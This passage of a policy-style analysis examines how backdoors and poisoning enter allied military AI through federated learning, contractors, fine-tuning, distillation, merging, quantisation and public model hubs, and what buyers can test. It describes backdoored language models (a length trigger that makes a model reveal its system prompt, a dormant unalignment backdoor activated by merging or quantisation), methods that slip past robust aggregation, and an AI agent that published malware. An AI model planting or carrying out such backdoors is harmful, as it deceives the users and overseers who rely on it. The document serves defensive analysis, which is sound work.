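| Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum probably does so badly because it discards all but one update in each round, so the model learns from one participant's unusual data at a time. More generally, the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a common way of detecting bad updates assumes that honest ones resemble a reference pattern. Honest updates from allies with different cameras, climates and enemies may not. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) reports that some defences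 work well when participants' data is similar but less well when it differs.

Attackers have also adapted to the robust rules. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes several methods that avoid extreme values. One makes small changes that stay within the normal spread of honest updates. Another exploits rules that keep the combined update close to the honest average without ensuring that it points in the same direction. When the honest average is small, a nearby update can point the opposite way.

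In a third attack, the compromised partner copies an honest partner's update. A defender has difficulty flagging the copy as abnormal because it is identical to a legitimate update, but it gives the honest partner's data extra influence. If four air forces in an alliance fly over desert and one flies over snow, copying a desert update would make the detector worse over snow.

### Attacks under realistic conditions

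Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most earlier studies made attackers far too powerful, often by assuming that they controlled a fifth to a half of all participants. For a phone keyboard with a billion users, a quarter of participants would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of participants more realistic for an attacker who poisons data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters the updates directly.

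At those levels, even plain averaging lost fairly little accuracy. On the photographs, data poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and direct changes to the updates reduced it to 82.9%. With a robust rule, the loss was at most about one percentage point, and norm-bounding protected the model about as well as more complicated methods. Limiting how much data each participant could use also helped against data poisoning.

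These results are less reassuring for an alliance, for two reasons. First, the attacks were meant to lower general accuracy, not to plant backdoors. Second, the protection came largely from random selection. A server that picks a few dozen phones out of thousands will usually pick no compromised ones, but in an alliance of five, every member takes part in every round. One compromised member is 20% of the participants, the level Shejwalkar and colleagues dismissed as unrealistic.

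The researchers also simulated 50 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. Data poisoning had no effect on this group, even with plain averaging. They did not test attacks in which someone takes over an organisation and alters its updates. They considered this unlikely because contracts bind the organisations, professionals maintain their software, and large breaches tend to be brief and to involve theft rather than changes to systems.

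That is a reasonable assumption for criminals who attack banks. It is much weaker for a wartime intelligence service that attacks an air force, because the service can sustain a long intrusion and has a strong reason to attempt one. The tampering with the LiteLLM library also shows that intruders do sometimes change software, if only for a few hours.

Chen and colleagues extended the argument to backdoors. They simulated 100 participants and let the attacker control between 1% and 10% of them. The server chose 10 participants at random each round and used plain averaging. Participants differed in their data, computing power and connections. Under the idealised conditions of earlier studies, several of the six attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under the more realistic conditions, the results varied widely. On one tabular dataset, one attack stayed effective while three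 others, including the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, did much worse. Several attacks still worked well on images and text.

More compromised participants didn't always make an attack stronger, and some successful attacks were easy to notice. In one case, the backdoor worked at a particular level of poisoning, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at that level too.

Random selection also matters here, because a participant with a one-in-ten chance of selection in each round has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. An allied air force would take part in all five. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about phones and sensors, and perhaps about a large fleet of drones that learn in the field, but they probably understate the danger from a compromised ally.

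Available software also rarely includes these defences. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for federated learning and found no built-in protection against poisoning in 11 of them.

### Language models and shared contractors

An attacker may not need to take over any partner. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied ten honest participants who fine-tuned a language model together, some or all of them on data that an outsider had poisoned. This could happen if several air forces bought labels or text from the same contractor.

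When the poison was spread evenly over all ten participants and made up 2% of the data, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time. At 6% or more, it worked about 95% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

With poisoning held at 10%, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten was affected and more than 60% of the time when four in ten were. Krum kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half were affected. Beyond that point, all the defences that Zhao and colleagues tested became much less effective, because poisoned updates were then the majority and no longer stood out. If five air forces used the same corrupt labelling firm, all five would be affected from the start.

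In these figures, one participant that trains honestly on poisoned data seems to have little influence, because the other nine counteract its effect. But the total amount of poison rose with the number of affected participants, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from each factor. An attacker who alters the update directly can also enlarge it, which an honest participant would not do.

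Partners may especially want to protect a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. *FedDetox* (2026) cites earlier work in which malicious participants undid this training by contributing harmful instructions, and traditional robust rules did not prevent it.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) finds that existing defences are often unstable with updates as large as those of language models. Partners usually train and send a small add-on called an adapter instead of the whole model. *Safe-FedLLM* reports that adapters from malicious participants differ measurably from honest ones, and uses the difference to reduce their influence. However, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that an adapter's two parts can each look normal while their combined effect is malicious, so a detector that checks the parts separately would miss it.

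### Secret updates can't be inspected

All these defences assume that the server can see each partner's update. Partners may object, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that reconstruct training data from updates. An air force that keeps its images on its own systems could therefore still expose them to whichever ally runs the server.

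Secure aggregation solves this problem by revealing only the total to the server. In one version, each partner splits its contribution into random-looking pieces and sends them to different servers. In the earlier example, the weighted contributions of A, B and C are 0.05, 0.06 and −2.11.

| Partner | Contribution | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 5.30 | −5.25 |
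| B | 0.06 | −2.10 | 2.16 |
| C | −2.11 | 1.45 | −3.56 |
| Total | −2.00 | 4.65 | −6.65 |

Each server adds up its own column, and the two totals sum to −2.00, the correct answer. Neither column reveals what any partner contributed. (Real systems use arithmetic that makes each piece completely random.) But the servers can't compute a median or run Krum, because these rules need the separate updates. The servers can detect that the total is strange, but they can't trace it to C. The system deliberately discards the same information that engineers lose when they merge data without source labels.

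Other privacy methods cause similar problems. *RAIN* (2026) explains that random noise blurs the distances between updates, which rules like Krum depend on. If the system also shuffles the updates to make them anonymous, it can't track which partners have behaved well.

Researchers have found several partial solutions. A partner can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is below a certain size without revealing anything else about it. This would stop C from sending −10.55, but a small update that plants a backdoor would pass. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions group testing as another option. The server sees totals for overlapping groups of partners and looks for the member that the bad groups have in common. In an alliance of five, the groups would have to be very small, so each total would reveal quite a lot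 about the group's members.

Choi and colleagues go further with a system that measures how well one partner's model performs on another's private data. It uses encrypted computation so that nobody sees the model or the data. In their experiments, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 50% under attacks designed to defeat it.

The check requires that fewer than half of the computers running it are corrupt, and assumes that only a small fraction of partners, such as 10%, are corrupt. Choi and colleagues mainly tested attacks that make a model worse in general. This kind of check would probably miss a backdoor, as other tests on clean images do.

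### Trials among allies

Kot and colleagues report that participants from 35 nations and organisations at NATO's main interoperability exercise tested data lakes as a way to find, retrieve and understand one another's data. The test covered whether the systems work together but not whether they can withstand an attacker.

The US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry funded research on federated learning in a programme called DAIS ITA. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario with the United States, Britain and a third partner called Kish. The partners either send their data to the United States for training or train their own models, which a server in the United States then combines.

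Verma and colleagues illustrated the second method with measurements of an electronic component instead of military images. Three sites measured the component under different conditions, and each trained a model that was accurate for only part of the component's range. Averaging the three models gave a poor result even though all three sites were honest. The researchers corrected this in two ways, and both came reasonably close to the true curve. They presented the results as graphs, without accuracy figures, and did not include a malicious partner.

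In the first repair, the sites exchange a small sample of their data. In the second, the system records the conditions that each model's training data covers, and combines models only where their coverage overlaps. Where only one partner has data, the system uses that partner's model alone. This is sensible if every partner is honest, but it gives a compromised partner full control over the system's output in conditions that only it has seen. If Kish is the only ally to have filmed a new drone, the system relies on Kish's model alone for that drone, even if Kish is compromised.

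Verma and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether to accept an ally's data. Let Q be the number of examples and ν the share that are wrong. A partner gains from sharing if

$$Q_{\text{new}}(1-\nu_{\text{new}}) > Q_{\text{old}}(1-\nu_{\text{old}})$$

or, in plain terms, if it ends up with more correct examples than before. Suppose an air force has 40,000 images, 2% of them mislabelled, and an ally offers 160,000 images that are all correct except for 250 that carry a backdoor. The number of correct images would rise from 39,200 to 198,950, and the share of wrong ones would fall from 2% to about 0.5%. The rule would recommend accepting the poisoned data, because it treats a deliberate error as no worse than an accidental one.

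They suggest that partners could also score each source's trustworthiness and reject data from those below a threshold. That would help against an ally with a bad record, but not against a reliable one that has a single bribed labeller.

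## How a compromised model reaches later users and buyers

Partners who train a model together know that they share it, but a company that later buys an adapted version may not know where it came from, and any backdoor in the original can carry over. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in their 2017 study *BadNets*. They planted backdoors in models that recognised American traffic signs, one of which read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a small yellow square on it. When they retrained a backdoored model on Swedish signs, the new model still made more mistakes when the trigger was present.

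That experiment covered one handover and one way of adapting a model, but a military model may be handed over several times and adapted in several ways before it reaches the people who depend on it.

### From developer to export customer

Suppose a developer publishes a general vision model, and an arms company fine-tunes it to find aircraft. An integrator compresses the result to fit a small processor and builds it into an interceptor drone. The defence ministry buys the interceptors. It also runs a larger version of the detector on its own servers and lets an ally send video to it. Some years later, a third country buys the export version of the interceptor. Contracts differ, but the recipients would typically be in these positions:

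| Recipient | What it receives | What it can inspect | What it hears about the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms company | Weights (the model's parameters) | Every parameter, and any behaviour it cares to test | A published description, seldom the data |
| Integrator | Weights | The same | Details of the company's own images, and second-hand information about the original model |
| Defence ministry | A sealed product, plus the weights if it insisted on them | Behaviour in trials | Whatever the contract requires |
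| Ally | Access to a service | Answers to the video it sends | Whatever the ministry agrees to release |
| Export customer | A sealed product | Behaviour in acceptance trials | Probably little beyond performance figures |

An engineer who has the weights can run unlimited tests, study the model's internal activity and train it further, whereas an ally with access to a service can only send inputs and look at the answers. The service's operator can also replace the model overnight, which makes the ally's earlier tests worthless but lets the operator repair a flaw for every user at once.

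The buyer of a sealed interceptor drone can test its model by flying it against target drones, but can do little else to examine it. A start-up that downloads a free model can therefore examine it more thoroughly than an air force that has bought a sealed one. Manufacturers have a good reason to seal their products, because an enemy that captured an unsealed drone would get a model to practise on.

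These recipients are unlikely to see the data the original model was trained on. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that developers don't always publish the data along with the model. A dishonest developer could also train on a poisoned dataset and then publish a clean one.

Even the original model's name can get lost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, notes that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network company Cisco which found that country-of-origin labels can hide the earlier models a product depends on. A model may be labelled "American" because an American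 firm did the last round of training, even if earlier rounds were done elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning

The integrator and the arms company both change the model, and either change might remove a backdoor. In the earlier experiments, some backdoors faded during fine-tuning on clean data and others persisted.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the later training is for a completely different task. The trigger is the length of the input, so there is no suspicious word or marking to find. The researchers used a dataset of programming tasks to teach a language model to reveal its system prompt (the operator's private instructions) whenever the input met the length condition. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from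 a clean original, so a buyer who checked its accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

A success rate of 40% may be enough for an attacker. If a backdoor in an aircraft detector faded to that level, and five marked drones each had an independent 40% chance of getting past it, the chance that at least one would get past is

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

### Distillation

In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers many questions and a smaller "student" learns to imitate the answers. Developers do this to get a model that is cheap to run or fits on a drone. The student starts with its own parameters, so it doesn't inherit the teacher's directly.

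Whether a distilled model picks up its teacher's backdoor depends on what it sees during training. If a ministry distils a detector using its own images and none of them shows the attacker's wing marking, the teacher's outputs will not show the hidden behaviour, and an ordinary backdoor should mostly be lost. The backdoor may survive if someone else supplies the training inputs or if the attacker has planned for distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) constructs backdoors designed to survive it.

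*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) examines where a student model's backdoor comes from. In one example, the teacher refuses an ordinary request if it ends with the rare string "tq". A student trained on questions that include this string may refuse too, but it could have learned this from the examples rather than from anything peculiar to the teacher. In tests on the Llama and Gemma model families, comparison models learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students, so the teacher added little. The questions used for distillation are therefore as sensitive as any other training data, even if the teacher is clean.

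The student may also respond to a broader or narrower range of triggers than the teacher. A student that refused after any odd string would be easier for a tester to catch. But if it responded to different strings, a tester who tried the teacher's exact trigger could see no refusal and wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They made a model favour a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists then sometimes named the same animal as its favourite. They saw the effect only when the two models came from the same base model.

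The shared origin matters because the links between certain numbers and certain animals arise by chance from a model's parameters, and they differ in models with other parameters. One hypothesis is that the model's tokens are entangled, so that anything that makes "wolf" more likely also slightly changes the probabilities of particular numbers. A student with the same starting parameters has the same links, so learning the numbers also teaches it the preference for the animal.

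Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how robust the effect is. They told the model Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and threw out any answer that contained anything else. They fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, then asked that copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

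The student learned through LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original table of parameters W₀ alone and trains a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are two narrow tables whose width is r, the rank. α scales the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, full fine-tuning changes 16 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 has 64,000.

The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It depended heavily on the system prompt. An untrained Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's standard system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt. The rate was 12.9% with no system prompt and 19.9% with one that called it ChatGPT. When Nief and colleagues turned off the correction at the single word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect vanished.

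They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. That is reassuring about accidents, but a buyer should still be careful, because the standard prompt works rather like a trigger here. A ministry that tests a model under one system prompt and uses it under another could miss a trait. The user's name played a similar role in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, where the student was also a copy of the teacher's base model.

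*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training a student on a teacher's numbers often strengthens related traits as well as the exact trait. Reading the data for its meaning won't reveal any of this. The simplest precaution for a developer who must learn from an untrusted teacher is to start the student from a different base model than the teacher's, but the student can still learn backdoors from ordinary triggered examples.

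### Merging and compression

Merging combines two fine-tuned versions of a model without any further training. In the simplest form, the new parameters are a weighted average of the old ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

With λ = 0.5, a parameter of 0.20 in model A and 0.60 in model B becomes 0.40. Averaging may weaken an ordinary backdoor, because the clean model's parameters move the result towards harmless values. But *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to work only after someone merges the model with another. Before the merger, even the correct trigger has no effect. Two allies could each test their own model honestly, find nothing and then create a working backdoor by merging the models.

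Compression can have a similar effect. A common form, quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware. An 8-bit version has at most 256 possible values for each parameter. If the parameters in a table range from −1.27 to 1.27, the possible values are about 0.01 apart, so 0.314 becomes 0.31. Rounding changes each parameter by no more than 0.005, but an attacker can adjust the original model so that it only just behaves safely and the combined effect of millions of these changes makes the compressed version unsafe.

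The merging study also tested its dormant backdoor, which undoes a model's safety training, under changes other than merging. It used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Version of the model | Attack success without the trigger | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| After 8-bit quantisation | 72.5% | 91.67% |

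The backdoor stayed dormant after fine-tuning, though the training was very light. Quantisation activated it but also made the model less safe in general, since the attack now succeeded 72.5% of the time without any trigger. A tester would notice this at once, but only if they tested the quantised version.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that earlier research had used quantisation to trigger hidden behaviour in object detectors as well. This matters for interceptors because an integrator usually has to compress a detector to make it fit. A certificate from tests on the original model is therefore weak evidence about the compressed model that flies. The acceptance test has to be run after the last change, on the exact file and processor that the troops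 will use.

### Poison in the well

Lohn's brief extends the argument from single models to the common pool of datasets, pretrained models and code libraries that developers draw on. Thousands of people can add to this pool, and users cannot find out who shaped every component. Attackers already target shared sources in ordinary software, and poison in a model is harder to spot than a flaw in a program. A poisoned model may therefore contaminate everything that depends on it.

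Lohn's brief cited strong precedents. Russian hackers got into many American companies and government agencies through the software company SolarWinds. In 2016 an undergraduate uploaded programs whose names resembled those of popular ones, and people using 23 US government accounts and two US military accounts installed them by mistake. The evidence about AI itself was thinner, because it came mostly from laboratory demonstrations. Lohn acknowledged that it was hard to know exactly how serious the risk was.

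In late 2022, as Smith and Ingram recount, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the main AI libraries. It collected files and user details from the computers that installed it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. The models were stored in Pickle, a format that can run code as soon as someone opens a file. Similar models were still appearing there a year later.

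Two cases from November 2026 show that the problem persists. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model several times. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm JFrog into an AI agent that had published a supposed Llama model. The model's files contained a password-stealing program instead of model weights. The agent first infected the computer it was working on and exposed its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

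These incidents support Lohn's claims that attackers use the shared pool and that developers trust it too readily. The danger is rare by Düzgün's count, at about one repository in 650,000. However, none of these cases involved a backdoor in a model's weights, the part of the argument that matters most for the aircraft detector.

### Malicious files and poisoned weights

Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer that opens it. It typically steals passwords or gives an outsider control of the machine, and it can do this even if the model works perfectly or the file contains no model. Poisoned weights, which are only numbers, load normally and do harm later, by making the model give a wrong answer.

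The difference matters for armed forces because many of their networks have no connection to the internet. On such a network, a program that steals passwords has nowhere to send them, but a detector that ignores marked aircraft still works as the attacker intended.

In one method that Düzgün describes, attackers altered the chat template, a short program that usually comes with a language model and turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The altered template added hidden instructions, either to every conversation or only when a certain phrase appeared. The model then behaved as if it had a backdoor, although its weights were unchanged. In the larger campaign, the attackers also hid a Windows program in unused space at the end of the model files. They switched on the template only later, so a user who had checked the model when it first appeared would have found no malicious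 instructions.

Düzgün's free tool removes such additions and rebuilds a clean file with the same weights. That fully eliminates this type of attack, but the tool copies any backdoor in the weights into the new file.

The public record may contain far more malicious code than poisoned weights partly because criminals can sell a stolen password the same day, whereas a backdoor is useful only if a valuable target adopts the model and later encounters the trigger. A state at war might be willing to wait. Malicious code in a file is also much easier to find than a backdoor in billions of weights, so the record would look much the same even if a few models did contain backdoors.

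Free models that individuals have modified would be a convenient place to hide a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face described as "abliterated", meaning that someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Comparing one of these models with the original would not settle whether it has a backdoor, because the weights are supposed to be different.

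### What a buyer can test

Every recipient in the chain can at least test how the model behaves. If a share q of test inputs happens to contain the trigger, the chance that n tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 images on average, a test on 10,000 images has a 37% chance of not including it. If it did appear, the tester would see one missed aircraft among thousands of images and would probably attribute it to ordinary error. If the trigger is a marking that nobody has ever painted on an aircraft, it won't appear in the test images, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

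Tests work better when they vary things that an attacker could use. Testers could try many input lengths and several system prompts on a language model, or add odd markings and objects to the images they give a detector. They can't cover every possibility, but each one they cover takes an easy option away from the attacker.

Scanners search for backdoors when the trigger is unknown, usually by looking for unusual patterns in the weights or in the model's internal activity. When Lohn wrote in 2021, CSET had found only one competition for such scanners, TrojAI, which was run by an American intelligence research agency and used only the simplest image models. Anthropic later reported that a simple probe, which measures activity along one direction inside the model, detected almost without error when test models were about to misbehave, though Anthropic had planted the backdoors in those models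 itself.

Harabor and colleagues tried to use the same idea to repair 16 backdoored language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They pushed the models' internal activity along a direction built from Anthropic's six test questions, but this worked no better than pushing it in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a buyer wouldn't know the trigger. This doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because a probe may still detect a backdoor that it can't switch off. But it suggests that a buyer who gets an alarm will often have to reject the model rather than repair it.

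Any detection rate for a scanner comes from tests on backdoors that researchers planted, and an enemy would avoid the kinds that scanners are known to catch. The false alarm rate matters too, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about 32,700 false alarms across the repositories that Düzgün searched, which contained five malicious ones. At the same rate, a ministry choosing among ten models would expect a false alarm only about once in ten purchases, so it could tolerate a higher rate and use a much more sensitive scanner than a public hub could.

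Scanning for malicious files is simpler, but scanners still miss some. Düzgün warns that antivirus programs did not recognise the compressed version of the hidden Windows program, and that checking only the last few kilobytes of a file misses it too. In the case ThreatRoundup describes, the attacker returned five hours later with a second fake model, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Smith and Ingram advise buyers to open a new model in an isolated environment first, which limits the damage when a scanner fails.

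### What a signature proves

Smith and Ingram also recommend digital signatures and checksums, which would stop an intruder who swapped the detector on its way to the integrator. Lohn complained in 2021 that AI libraries often skipped such checks or relied on MD5, an outdated hash function that lets attackers create a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash.

As with signed data, a valid signature confirms who issued the model but not that it is clean, because people who upload malicious models could sign them too.

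The developer's signature also stops matching once a model is adapted, because fine-tuning, merging and quantisation all change the file. The integrator then has to add its own signature. By the time an interceptor reaches an export customer, the manufacturer's signature may be the only one the customer can check. The customer can use it to confirm that the manufacturer supplied the model, but not to check the public model it was built on. To preserve more of the history, each firm would have to keep the signed version it received and a record of what it changed.

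The export customer is in the worst position, because it can't run a scanner on a sealed product. It could ask the manufacturer to let a laboratory that both sides trust examine the weights before the sale. The laboratory would need the final, compressed version. The customer would also need a way to confirm that the drones contain that version, such as a matching hash reported by each drone's hardware.

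### How far Chinese models have spread

The House committees' report on Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November 2026, is some of the best recent evidence of how far a model can spread beyond its developer. Anyone can download and adapt these models. The committees' Republican chairs examined three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

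IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

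Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one anything, so sales figures show very little about how widely people use these models. Downloads give a rough idea. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, puts the Chinese share of downloads from Hugging Face at 41%. But many downloads never lead to a product, and three companies are a small sample, so the extent of use remains uncertain. The committees also found that much of the use is hard to track.

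This evidence shows exposure, not poisoning. The House Homeland Security Committee worries that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. That concern is reasonable, but users can notice a political slant and researchers can measure it, unlike a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger. The committees also find that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and the same limits apply to tests of American models.

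Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but it would not affect a backdoor, because the weights are the same on any server.

The committees compare the situation with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually had to spend $5 billion to replace. Inspectors could find that equipment by looking for it, but a renamed model inside someone else's product is much harder to locate.

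### Who has to warn the next buyer?

If a developer discovers a backdoor in its model, a warning has to reach everyone who uses a version of it. But the developer may not know who the final users are. The drone manufacturer knows its customers but may never hear about the flaw, particularly if it bought the detector from a firm that had renamed it.

Open models make this worse because they often come without a contract. Two of the most common licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, provide the material "as is", without warranty. They let users change, sell and pass on the material, and they don't oblige the developer to report defects. Users must keep certain notices, and under Apache 2.0 anyone who changes a file must also say so. These notices could help a later buyer identify the original model, but they don't describe the training data.

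According to the House committees, some Chinese developers' new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The purpose appears to be commercial and strategic, but signed agreements also give a developer a list of large users it could choose to warn about a compromised model.

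A sealed military product normally comes with a contract and falls under arms-export controls. Under US rules, a foreign buyer needs US government approval before passing controlled equipment or technical data to another country. Such rules govern who may have a technology and don't require anyone to show that a model is free of backdoors. But they do create records linking the exporter to the final owner, which open downloads lack. An exporting government could use those records to warn owners of a compromised model.

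A government that finds a backdoor in a model it has exported might not want to warn its customers. The enemy would learn from a warning that its attack had failed, and other customers would learn that the product has a serious flaw. The warning may also reveal how the government found the backdoor. During a war, a ministry could repair its own interceptors first and tell export customers months later, while they keep relying on a detector it knows is unsafe. A buyer with enough bargaining power can insist on a contractual deadline for warnings and on the names of all the models and datasets used to build the product. A small country that buys a few dozen drones may have to accept the terms it is offered.

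The House committees' recommendations would partly fill this gap, at least in the United States. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a product. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban would be hard to enforce without the inventory, because a contractor can't remove a model that it doesn't know it has. The inventory would be useful for models from any country, because users of American and allied models also need to receive warnings about them.

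## What defence partners gain and lose by sharing

Allies are better placed than a small export customer because they can negotiate what they share and on what conditions. To negotiate well, they need to know what they lose by sharing. Governments complain of many harms, from leaks to lost sales, and only some of these involve an attacker.

### The security cost

The security downside of sharing is the extra harm a partner should expect from attackers because it shares, plus the work it does to limit that harm.

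Much of the extra harm comes through other partners' weaknesses. A force that shares depends on its partners' networks, staff and contractors, which it can't inspect or repair. A large or rich ally can also be the weak point. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) mentions an intelligence leak from the US administration that made Europeans worry about how NATO's strongest member handles military secrets.

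An owner that shares data or a model also loses control over what partners do with it. A partner with a copy of a dataset can hand it to a contractor, use it to train a model for export, or keep it after the alliance has fallen apart. The owner can forbid all this in a contract, but it can't get the copy back. This loss of control harms security to the extent that it brings the data or model closer to an enemy, or stops the owner from withdrawing something it knows to be compromised.

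Sharing also creates work, because someone has to vet the partners, approve the systems and inspect what arrives. By late 2025 NATO had built a cloud for Ukraine's classified battlefield data and hoped to open it in January 2026. Tom Goffus, the alliance's assistant secretary general for operations, said the equipment was ready but NATO had no policy for accrediting it, or certifying it as safe to use, according to Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine's classified battle data* (2025). In the United States, foreign disclosure officers and the data's owners often have to approve each release to an ally separately, as Kot and colleagues describe.

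The security costs of sharing are those that would disappear if nobody wanted to attack. Defence contractors fear that a government with access to their data will pass it to competitors, which is a commercial cost because the fear would remain without any attackers. European governments worry about relying on an ally whose politics they can't predict, which is mainly a political cost. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European governments must be able to use military AI without the United States. Either cost may matter more than the security cost, but the remedies differ. Generous royalties, for example, might settle a commercial dispute but wouldn't stop a bribed labeller from poisoning the data.

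### How exposure grows with membership

Suppose each of N members has an independent chance p per year of a breach that matters to all of them. The chance of at least one such breach is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With p at 2%, ten members face a chance of about 18% a year, and NATO's 32 members face about 48%. Pooling also reduces the part of a model's error that comes from having too little data, which gives a rough measure of the benefit. In common cases, this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If every member brings the same amount of similar data, the yearly risk and this error change as follows.

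| Members | Chance of a breach that matters to all | Error from limited data, compared with training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% |
| 3 | 6% | 58% |
| 10 | 18% | 32% |
| 32 | 48% | 18% |

The second member cuts this error by almost a third. The tenth cuts it only from 33.3% to 31.6% of the original level, but adds 1.7 percentage points of exposure, nearly as much as the second did. On these assumptions, a club of similar members should stay fairly small. The case for admitting an ally is stronger if it has data that nobody else has, because more desert footage won't prepare a detector for snow. Partners should therefore care more about what a candidate's data covers than about how much data it has.

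The 48% figure is correct only if breaches are independent, which is doubtful because members, like the ten separate stores, may share a labelling firm or a software library. Suppose each member still has a 2% risk, but half of it comes from a shared supplier whose compromise would hit everyone. The chance of at least one breach among 32 members falls to about 28%, but the chance that all 32 are breached at once rises from practically zero to 1% a year.

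Members also differ in risk. If 31 members each have a 0.5% risk and a 32nd has a 20% risk, the alliance's overall risk is about 31% with the weak member and 14% without it. A competent attacker looks for the weakest member and may concentrate on it, which would raise its risk above 20%.

All this assumes that a breach at one member matters to all the others. That depends mostly on what the breached member has permission to do.

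| What a weak member may do | What an enemy that takes it over can do to the others |
|---|---|
| Put questions to a shared service | Practise against the service |
| Train on a partner's platform and take the model home | Search the model for weaknesses that the others' models probably share |
| Fetch copies of data | Steal everything the member may fetch |
| Add data or labels | Poison models that train on the shared dataset |
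| Supply or update shared models | Plant a backdoor in all of them |

A breach of a member with read-only access can expose the other members' secrets, but if an attacker poisons that member's own model, the damage doesn't reach the others unless it passes the model on. The risk of theft therefore depends on how many members can read the data, and the risk of poisoning on how many can contribute to it. If there are 30 readers and three contributors, each with an independent 2% chance of being breached in a year, the annual chance that a breach exposes the data is about 45%, while the chance that one lets in false data is about 6%. Alliances often grant both kinds of access at once, although they are separate decisions.

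### Why members underinvest

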